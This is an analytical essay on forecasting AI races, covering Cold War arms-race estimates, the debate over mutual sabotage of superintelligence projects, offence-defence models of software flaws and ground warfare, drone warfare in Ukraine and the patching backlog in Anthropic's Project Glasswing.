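After failing to foresee the Soviet atomic bomb, American intelligence overestimated the Soviet bomber force. In July 1955 American observers at an air show near Moscow counted 28 new long-range bombers. By most accounts there were only 18, and ten of them flew past twice. Intelligence analysts then predicted that the Soviets could have as many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960. The Soviets turned out to have fewer than 200, but by then Congress had given the US Air Force roughly $900 million more than the president had asked for.

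Flights by the U-2 spy plane, which began in 1956, disproved the bomber gap, but Americans soon feared a missile gap instead. The Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Official American estimates allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. In September 1961, analysts used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, far fewer than the United States had.

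Even after the overestimate of Soviet missiles was corrected, Kennedy's government went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Within about ten years, the Soviets had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The overestimate was not the only cause, but it helped start the arms race that contributed to this Soviet lead.

In Richardson's model, a side that always overestimates its rival's weapons by a factor of two behaves as if its k were twice as large. In the worked example, kl is 0.25 and ab is 1, so the race stops being stable if one side overestimates the other by a factor of four. The forecast of 800 bombers was too high by more than a factor of four.

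Some of these errors also benefited the people who made them. The air force, which would operate the new bombers and missiles, usually gave higher estimates of Soviet numbers than the army and navy did. When an AI company warns that a competitor is close behind, a forecaster should likewise ask what the company stands to gain, and look for evidence from someone with no stake in the answer.

### Reactions other than matching

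Real rivals have more choices than the ones in Richardson's model, who can only build more or fewer weapons of the same kind. A rival may let the leader do the expensive work and then copy the result. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the United States develop the most advanced AI first if China expected to be better at putting the technology to use. China would then have little reason to attack American projects, but it would make spying on them a priority.

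Rivals may form alliances, as Britain did with France and Russia. They may take less care so they can move faster. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says AI companies are already doing this. Or they may turn to a different weapon. In the First World War, Germany's submarines did far more damage to Britain than its expensive battleships did.

A rival may also attack before the leader is ready. American officials considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union and rejected it, but Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981. Iraq responded with a larger, more secret programme. Such attacks are rare, and the blogger thezvi points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that several states, including North Korea, correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop them from getting nuclear weapons.

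Rivals may agree to limit themselves. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that a traditional arms-control treaty could work for AI. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies whose members would make military AI recognisable by following common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to large markets.

To include several reactions in one forecast, a forecaster can give each a probability and an effect on the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is six months ahead:

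| Rival's reaction | Probability | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing new | 20% | 6 months |
| Spends more on its own project | 50% | 4 months |
| Steals the model | 20% | 1 month |
| Sabotages the leader | 10% | 0 months |

The average remaining lead is 3.4 months, a little over half the lead the developer would have if its rival did not react. The probabilities are the weak part of this calculation, and they depend on the developer's behaviour. A developer with poor security should expect more theft, and one that announces that it intends to dominate should expect more sabotage.

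### Threats to sabotage AI projects

Sabotage is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rivals could not trust it to hold back. A rival would therefore try to stop the project first by hacking it, secretly damaging its data centres or, as a last resort, bombing them. If every major power expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction.

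"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which states hold back from seeking dominance through AI because they expect rivals to sabotage their projects. The paper argues that something like this already exists, because leading AI projects depend on huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect. It also calls on governments to make this deterrence more stable, for example by agreeing on steps of escalation, allowing inspections and building data centres far from cities.

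Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, turns the prediction into three steps, with China threatening an American project, and gives his own probability for each:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

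The product is about 25%. The probabilities can be multiplied because each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance that attacks will delay American AI is the product of the first two steps, or 42%. The 17-point difference is the chance that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down, which is the most dangerous outcome. These probabilities are one person's judgements. If each step's probability were ten points lower, the final figure would be 15%, and if ten points higher, 39%.

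James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason to lower the first number. He doubts that even very advanced AI could make a state confident of destroying a well-prepared nuclear force in a first strike, since the defender can hide, move and duplicate its weapons. A nuclear power that understood this would have less to fear from falling behind, but the leaders who would order the attack might not believe it.

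**Detection.** A state can't stop a project it hasn't noticed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. A state might also attack a rival that is only buying chips for ordinary cloud services. If both sides fear acting too late, each may want to strike first.

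In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence and that inspections would reduce them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) had already pointed out that this remedy is circular. A state needs a credible threat to make its rival accept inspections, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor information would be dangerous in any race, but a policy of attacking on that information makes mistakes more harmful.

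Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest fully automated AI research as the line that a rival must not cross. MIRI objects that progress after that point might be too fast for anyone to respond to, and that a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also think the line can be somewhat vague. The line for cyberattacks on the American power grid is vague too, and no state has tried to bring the grid down.

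Even a well-timed attack may only delay a rival. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. It also notes that an AI developer can restart training from a saved copy. In the wargames MIRI's author had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. According to thezvi, it isn't clear what a few months of delay would achieve.

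A delay of a few months could matter a good deal if the lead is short. A developer that is six months ahead and loses four to sabotage has two left. If capability doubles every 3.5 months, its advantage falls from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 1.5. The attacker loses this benefit if the victim retaliates and slows the attacker's project by the same amount.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare mutual sabotage with nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, see who launched it and expect a devastating reply. None of this is as clear for an AI project or an attack on one. The attacker must also fear retaliation. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

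Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison is misplaced. Their strategy depends on disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it can work even if nobody knows who did it. Starting with small attacks would also let each side show how seriously it takes the matter before anyone fires a missile. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers become good at resisting hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

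Analysts disagree about how much states should protect their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja don't want states to harden them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. Resilience also protects against thieves and other criminals.

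The objections are stronger against open attacks than against covert ones. States already spy on and hack each other, so covert interference with a leading AI project is quite likely. A missile strike on a nuclear power's data centres is much less likely. In a forecast, it is best to treat sabotage as a probable source of delay and to give open conflict a separate, smaller probability. The attacker may not be the closest competitor. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

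### Where arms-race models fail

Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. In his figures, which the lecture notes reproduce, the four countries' combined spending rose from £199 million to £289 million. The equations seem to fit remarkably well. The part of the total above £195 million was about £4 million in the first year, then £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million, so it roughly doubled every year.

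This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Richardson had only four yearly changes to fit and left out Britain. Germany accounted for more than half of the last and largest increase. Smith adds that steady exponential growth can also come from causes inside each country, or from both sides reacting to someone else, so the same numbers would fit those explanations too.

Later attempts to estimate k and l from military spending have mostly failed to find stable values. India and Pakistan were among the better cases. According to Smith, their spending from 1962 to 1997 looked like action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both tested nuclear weapons. The results also change with the measure of spending and even with the exchange rate. A forecaster should therefore try a range of values for k and l and distrust any single fitted value.

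Domestic causes can also make a rival look more reactive than it is. Shipbuilders want orders, officers want promotion and politicians want jobs in their districts. AI companies would buy many of their chips even without a competitor, because customers pay for the results. The best test is what a rival does when the leader slows down. Britain ordered only two large warships in 1908, yet Germany ordered four, as German law required. That suggests Germany had strong domestic reasons to build and was not simply reacting to Britain.

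Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but people sometimes do stop to think. By 1912 the German government was struggling to pay for both a growing navy and a growing army, and it gave priority to the army. In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and scrap many of those they had. In the equations, a race either settles or goes on for ever, so a forecaster has to add a separate estimate of the chance that one side runs out of money, changes its government or signs an agreement.

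## Working out whether shared technology favours attack or defence

Suppose the criminal group and the banks get the same model on the same day and can afford to run it equally often. Neither has a lead, but the group may still steal more than before if the model is more useful for breaking into systems than for protecting them, or less if it is more useful for protecting them.

Scholars disagree about how to measure whether technology favours attack or defence. Robert Jervis, who analysed the security dilemma, thought the ease of attack depended on how much an investment in attack achieves compared with an investment in defence, and on how much a side gains by moving first. Most later definitions cover only the investments. In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones defined the offence-defence balance as the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's that the attacker needs to win. If a state must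 spend $3 million to defeat one that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

These two definitions can give different answers when both sides grow. If the balance is always 3:1, a $6 million attacking force is just enough to defeat a $2 million defending force, and a technology that doubles both sides' strength doesn't change the outcome. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio starts from a particular defender's forces, so it can change as those forces grow.

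If both sides' resources grow equally, the defender might benefit more than the attacker. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because the attacker can go round it, but a wall twice as long closes the border. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany attacked through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, think the defence would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

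### Two measures of the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a contest with a general contest success function:

expected success = F(A, D)

F can take forms other than the earlier formula, A / (A + D). Success could mean the chance of victory, the area captured or the number of bank accounts emptied. A and D could be sums of money or amounts of capability, such as flaws found per week. The choice of unit matters because a new tool that finds ten times as many flaws per dollar raises A tenfold if A is measured in flaws, but doesn't change A if it is measured in dollars.

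They derive two measures from this function. The *ratio for success* is how much the attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to expect a given result. *Success from a ratio* is how well the attacker can expect to do with given investments on each side, such as equal amounts. A forecaster can then ask how either measure changes as both sides invest more.

### The software model

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to the search for software flaws. A program has N flaws. An attacker and a defender both look for them, and each unit of effort finds one flaw until there are none left. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker gets a zero-day only when it finds a flaw that the defender has missed:

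expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The term min(N, A) is the number of flaws the attacker finds. It equals the attacker's effort, but can't exceed the number of flaws that exist. The rest of the formula is the share of all flaws the defender has missed. Since the two sides search independently, the defender has, on average, missed the same share of the flaws the attacker finds.

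With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days | Effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 | Impossible |

By both measures, the advantage shifts towards the attacker and then towards the defender as investment rises. At equal effort, the attacker's expected number of zero-days rises from 0.9 to 2.5 and then falls to zero. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs 1.1 times the defender's effort when the defender invests 1, 0.4 times when the defender invests 5, and 1.1 times when the defender invests 9. When the defender invests 10, no amount of effort is enough.

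Expected zero-days stop rising and start to fall once the defender has found half the flaws. This holds for any fixed ratio of effort, as long as the attacker invests no more than twice as much as the defender. The same improvement on both sides can therefore raise or lower expected zero-days, depending on where the sides start. When a new model makes both sides ten times as productive, expected zero-days rise from 0.475 to 2.5 if each side started with an effort of 0.5, but fall from 0.9 to zero if each started with an effort of 1.

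For a criminal group that needs only one way into a bank, the expected number of zero-days can be misleading. When both sides have found nine of the ten flaws, the defender has missed only one, but there is a 90% chance that the group has found it. The group's chance of having at least one zero-day is 90% or more whenever both sides have found the same number of flaws, from one to nine. It drops to zero only when the defender finds the last flaw, so the defender can do a great deal of work before this attacker is any worse off.

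### How the model's assumptions matter

The model assumes that each unit of effort finds a new flaw until none are left, but in practice the last flaws are usually harder to find. If each unit of effort instead finds a tenth of the flaws that the side has not yet found, the number of zero-days still peaks when the defender has found about half of the flaws, but then falls slowly. The attacker expects 2.3 zero-days instead of none when each side's effort is 10, and still expects 0.4 when each side's effort is 30.

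A second assumption is that nobody adds new flaws, but banks change their software all the time. If programmers add four flaws a month and the defender takes an average of three months to find each one, about 12 will be undiscovered at any time. If the defender takes a week, there will be about one. The number never stays at zero, and if programmers use AI to write ten times as much code with the same rate of mistakes, the defender has to find flaws ten times faster to keep the number from rising. Garfinkel and Dafoe report in their shorter article that the security expert Bruce Schneier has suggested tools will eventually find and fix every flaw in a given piece of software. This is more plausible for an old program that rarely changes than for a new banking app.

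The assumption of independent searches matters most when both sides have the same model. If the attacker and defender each find five of ten flaws independently, the attacker expects 2.5 zero-days. If they run the same model in the same way and it finds the same five flaws for both, the attacker gets none. If the attacker adapts the model to look where others don't and finds exactly the five flaws the defender missed, all five are zero-days.

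The evidence on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws predates models like Astra. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found it too, so defenders' searches do little to reduce the flaws attackers can use. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that the best later study supported him but was not conclusive. They also suggest that attackers and defenders may find more of the same flaws when they use automated tools, which would help defenders. That possibility gives banks a reason to look for flaws with the open-weight models that criminals are likely to use, even if the banks have access to better models.

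### Gaps and saturation

Their model of a ground invasion follows the same pattern. An attacker can strike at any of several places along a border. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker packs as many as it can into a few places. Defenders have cover, so the attacker needs more troops than the defender wherever it attacks. But only so many troops can fight in one place without getting in each other's way.

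For example, suppose there are ten places, each with room for 10,000 troops on each side, and an attacker loses two troops for each defender it overcomes. If both armies have 20,000 troops, the defender has 2,000 at each place. The attacker sends 10,000 to each of two places, loses 4,000 at each, and gets 12,000 through. If both armies have 40,000, only 8,000 get through. If both have 50,000, the defender has 5,000 at each place and nobody gets through.

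Both models meet four conditions that, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe, are together enough to make growth help first the attacker and then the defender:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every weak point.
- At lower levels of investment, there are gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every weak point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

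Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition that the defender can cover every weak point, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting its target and the ship fires two at each incoming missile, about 9% of the missiles will get through. That is nine out of 100, or 90 out of 1,000, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. If a few hits are enough to sink the ship, growth on both sides helps only the attacker.

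Defensive drones might work better than interceptor missiles, because they can hover, coordinate and perhaps attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that enough drones could fill the air around the place they are defending. A forecaster therefore has to consider what each technology does at a weak point, as well as how many units each side has.

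### The mistake before 1914

Intuition about the balance can be wrong, as it was before the First World War. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) describes how generals and politicians across Europe believed that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short, although machine guns, barbed wire, faster-firing rifles and railways all helped the defender. Several conflicts, from the American Civil War to Japan's war with Russia in 1904–05, had already shown the defender's advantage.

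The French general Ferdinand Foch wrote that "nothing is easier than to give a mathematical demonstration" that better guns help the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If better guns let everyone fire ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

Foch correctly assumed that both sides would have the new weapon, but he compared them by the difference in bullets fired. That difference grows whenever both sides multiply their fire, even though the ratio stays at 2:1. He also ignored that the attackers must cross open ground while the defenders lie behind cover. If the crossing takes five minutes and one defensive shot in 50 hits, the defenders hit 100 attackers at the old rate of fire and up to 1,000 at the new one. The attackers also fire faster, but many of their bullets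 hit earth.

The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi thought that larger armies would also favour the attacker, because a large defending army would take longer to move into position. The invasion model predicts the opposite, since larger armies leave fewer gaps. By the end of 1914, an almost continuous line of trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea.

Foch's argument about weapons was wrong, but historians disagree about how widely his mistake was shared. *The New History of World War I* argues that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and understood what modern warfare would be like. Some offensive plans also had political causes. France, for instance, needed to be able to attack Germany to help Russia, whatever its generals thought about machine guns. An army's plans are therefore weak evidence of whether its officers thought attack or defence had the advantage.

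Garfinkel and Dafoe's distinction between having more of an existing weapon and having a new kind helps explain the failure. The effect of a new kind is harder to predict because soldiers have to discover by trial and error how to use it. By the same reasoning, forecasters can say more about faster searches for familiar software flaws than about new kinds of attack, such as those aimed at the AI agents that banks now use.

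### Cheap drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a recent test with small drones, which both sides have. Russia was slower to adopt them but then adapted, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*. Ukraine reportedly made 4 million drones in 2025. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, writes that Ukraine's drone units make up 20% of its military personnel and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. He was Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, so he isn't neutral, but Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, also put the share of casualties from drones at 80% in an interview with ChinaTalk.

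Zagorodnyuk thinks drones currently favour the defender on the ground. Troops who gather for a large attack are usually spotted and hit before they reach the enemy. Russia has responded by sending forward a few soldiers at a time. Vivdych (2026) writes in *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes* that a Ukrainian brigade near Lyman was still reporting groups of two to four in late November 2026. Such groups can slip through gaps in a thinly held line, but turning that into a breakthrough is hard.

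Russian advances in Ukraine have been extremely slow. According to *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts*, from the American think tank CSIS, Russian troops advanced just under 50 kilometres from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk between February 2024 and January 2026. That is about 70 metres a day, slower than the Allied advance at the Somme in 1916. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, from July 2026, gives averages of 50 to 90 metres a day for three parts of the front.

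| Period | Net change in territory held by Russia | Russian casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gain of about 4,831 sq km | About 35,000 a month |
| April and May 2026 | Loss of about 400 sq km | Over 30,000 a month |
| October 2026 | Loss of about 27 sq km | 54,400 |
| November 2026 | Gain of just under 20 sq km | 68,104 |

The figures for 2025 and the spring of 2026 come from CSIS. UNITED24 Media reported the 2025 estimates, and NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* reported the territorial loss for the spring. The territorial figures for the autumn come from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), another American think tank. The October figures are in Moroziuk (2026), *Russia's advance in Ukraine has slowed significantly, Air Assault Forces commander says*, and the November figures are in Smart and Pfarrer (2026), *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square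 Miles in November*. The autumn casualty counts are from Ukraine's General Staff, which has a reason to count high.

In 2025 Russia suffered about 87 casualties for each square kilometre it gained. In November 2026, by Ukraine's count, it suffered about 3,400 for each square kilometre of net gain. Net figures can exaggerate the change, because Ukraine took back some ground while Russia was advancing elsewhere. Before subtracting the ground they lost, Russian troops seized or consolidated 197 square kilometres that month, at about 350 casualties per square kilometre. If the true number of casualties was half what Ukraine claimed, that rate was still twice the 2025 rate.

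CSIS estimates that Russia suffered nearly eight casualties for each Ukrainian one in the first half of 2026, compared with two or three for much of the war, and largely credits Ukraine's use of drones, including ones with AI. The defender's advantage doesn't explain all of this gap. If drones only helped whichever side was defending, Ukraine should have found it just as hard to attack. Yet Russia lost more ground than it gained in several months of 2026, and *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian operation near Lyman thwarted a Russian attempt to surround the main fortified cities of the Donetsk region. The most likely explanation is that drones made movement dangerous for both armies and that Ukraine was also using them better. A forecaster who wants to isolate the effect of a shared technology should look at how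 each side does when it attacks.

Drones have had a different effect on attacks from the air. Zagorodnyuk reports that Russia was recently sending almost 1,000 long-range drones a night to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. When 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, stopping them cost far more than the drones did. To illustrate with invented prices, a defender who destroys a $30,000 drone with a $600,000 missile spends 20 times as much as the attacker. A defender using $5,000 interceptor drones that hit half the time would spend an average of $10,000 per drone destroyed, a third of what the attacker spends. Ukraine has developed interceptor drones partly to cut the cost of defence.

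Drones have favoured the defender on the ground and often the attacker in the air. Zagorodnyuk warns that the defender's advantage on the ground may not last, because both armies change their equipment within months, weeks or sometimes days. A forecast about drones should therefore specify the kind of attack and the date.

### Objections to the whole idea

Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, argues that the balance between attack and defence depends mainly on strategy and tactics rather than technology, and reports that his theory fits the evidence better. According to the review *Military Power* (2005), his book of the same name argues that how an army uses its forces matters as much as how many it has and how advanced their weapons are. The German advance in the spring of 1918 offers some support. German troops moved forward about 60 kilometres in two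 weeks on a front that had barely moved for years. They had more artillery and new weapons by then, but they also used short surprise bombardments and sent small groups past strongpoints instead of attacking them head-on.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model assumes that both sides place their troops as well as possible, so it leaves out the differences in skill that Biddle considers most important. His objection does not refute the model's account of troop numbers. A 1991 study led by Biddle used a far more detailed invasion model and also found that growth in troop numbers first helps the attacker and then the defender. But a forecaster should still allow for each side's skill, because a bank that runs a strong AI model on the wrong systems may do worse than one that uses a weaker model well.

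Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, is more sceptical of the usual view that some inventions favour attack and others favour defence. He examined railways, improved artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons, and concluded that technology occasionally favours one or the other, but that leaders' beliefs about the balance have little effect on whether they go to war. That second conclusion matters more for forecasting whether an actor will attack than for forecasting what its attack could achieve.

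Others defend a narrower version of the concept. Glaser and Kaufmann think critics have exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. Blagden says in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021) that analysts must judge military technology in its geographical setting, since a tank, for example, is a better weapon for crossing a plain than for invading an island.

Another objection is that the balance rarely changes much. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The rate of deaths in war shows no clear trend from 1400 to 2013, though weapons changed enormously. The proposed explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes each attacker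 more vulnerable.

This argument is useful against forecasts that one invention will suddenly make all defence impossible. But it confuses the offence-defence balance with the balance of power. If two equally strong states both become better at attacking, neither gains power over the other, but both become less safe. Deaths in war also depend on how often states choose to fight, so they are a poor measure of how easy it is to attack. The argument is weakest for attackers with little to protect. A criminal group must hide its members and money, but it has no customers, branches or payment systems that a bank could attack in return.

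### No single answer for AI and hacking

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in hacking, nine that defenders do, and 48 propositions by other researchers about the nature of cyber conflict. He then considered how AI might affect each of them and listed 44 likely effects. Some help attackers and others help defenders, and he found no single answer about which side AI favours.

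The debate can go on for so long because arguments from both lists can be true of the same robbery. One argument for defenders is that attackers must get through every layer of defence, and one for attackers is that they need only one success. The group needs only one bank to make a mistake, but it may have to defeat several protections inside that bank before it can move any money. Defenders also choose how to build their networks and can watch what happens on them, while attackers choose the target and the time and have less bureaucracy.

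Lohn doubts that it is possible, or even desirable, to define a single balance between attack and defence in hacking. The balance could refer to the likelihood of an attack, the money each side spends, the damage, or the power to threaten. Even the cost of attacking is uncertain, and he notes that estimates for offensive operations in an earlier study differed by a factor of a million. He thinks it is more useful to ask how AI will change the current balance and what could shift it towards defence.

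In its summary of the review, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, says defenders could gain more than attackers if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and AI reliably does the security work that now overwhelms them. They could then also use their control of their own networks to slow attackers down. But defenders could lose that advantage by adding AI tools that are easy to attack, or by giving one system access to too much information. A bank that removes its manual controls may also find it harder to keep operating during an attack.

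### Using the balance in a forecast

A forecaster can learn a good deal by asking a narrower question than whether hacking as a whole favours attackers, such as whether better search tools will give criminals more or fewer usable flaws in a particular payment program over the next year. It helps to know whether the defender can realistically cover all the weak points. This may be possible for an old payment program, which has a limited number of flaws, but not for a bank's staff, because criminals can keep inventing new ways to deceive them.

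For the payment program, the forecaster also needs to know how many of its flaws the defenders have already found. A simple method that biologists use to count animals can estimate this. Two teams search the program independently. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 30% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 30% of all the flaws, which implies a total of about 100. Together the teams have found 58, more than half, so further improvement on both sides should reduce the number of zero-days.

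The estimated total will be too low if both teams use the same model or look in the same places, because their lists will overlap more. If the overlap had been 24 instead of 12, for example, the estimated total would have been 50, with 46 already found. Teams with different models and methods give a safer estimate, though some flaws may be hard for all of them to find.

The model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. A bank that has found 58 flaws but repaired only 20 is still short of the halfway point, and its list of the other 38 would be very valuable to a thief.

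## Allowing for the time defenders need

A strong model protects a bank only after someone has used it to find a weakness, someone else has repaired the weakness, and the bank has installed the repair. A forecaster should therefore estimate when defenders will get the model, when they will find the weakness, and when the repair will be installed, though many forecasts estimate only the first of these dates.

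The time for which a flaw is open to an attacker with an equal tool is roughly

exposure = access delay + time to find + time to repair and install − attacker's lag

with access delay and lag both counted from the day the first actor has the tool. If the result is negative, the exposure is zero.

Suppose a bank gets the model on the first day, finds a flaw after a month, and takes another five months to write, test and install the repair. If a criminal group gets an equal model after five months, it has one month to use the flaw. If the bank gets the model two months late, the group has three months. A better model that finds the flaw in a day saves the bank at most one month, because the repair still takes five.

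### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build working attacks on them without human help. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders the lead. Ridge Security, a security company, lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation among the partners. In June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It later widened a separate scheme that lets vetted security professionals use its strongest models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

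Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, says that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

Repairs were much slower, at least in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%.

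Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. First, most reports were recent, and its policy gave maintainers 90 days before it published details. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. Third, many maintainers were overloaded, partly because other people were sending them large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also said that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure is too low if it covers only the bugs that maintainers had already fixed.

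Later figures help to separate these reasons, but they cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared with the 14%. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May counts in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November counts on the same dashboard.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
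| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share doubled. Over those five months, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and learned of about 23 patches a week.

The shortfall in patches can't be mostly because the reports are recent. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, and even if all 629 patches were for flaws in those reports, they would cover only 39% of them more than five months later. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of those reports without a human check, so some needed no patch, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws quietly. But overload still seems to be a large part of the reason.

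The pressure on maintainers increased in October, when Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that leaves more of the checking to the projects themselves. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws grew from 2,736 entries on 8 September to 7,349 on 2 November. Maintainers sped up only slightly in that period, with patches on Anthropic's dashboard rising from about 21 a week over the summer to about 26 a week.

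### How far to trust the Glasswing figures

Critics have challenged these numbers on several grounds. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that the data looked "fishy", that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic would not release details (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found only 217 fixes marked in the ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. It also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner. They had confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and judged it partly right. He points out that outsiders can see only the open-source work, because companies such as Microsoft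 and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without telling anyone.

A model's severity ratings can also mislead forecasters. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looks at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A forecaster who relies on a model's count of serious flaws may therefore count about 1.8 times as many as the maintainers would.

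None of this supports the forecast that defenders are safe once they have the tool. If the flaws are less serious than Anthropic thought, finding them is both less dangerous and less useful, but defenders still need time to fix the flaws after finding them.

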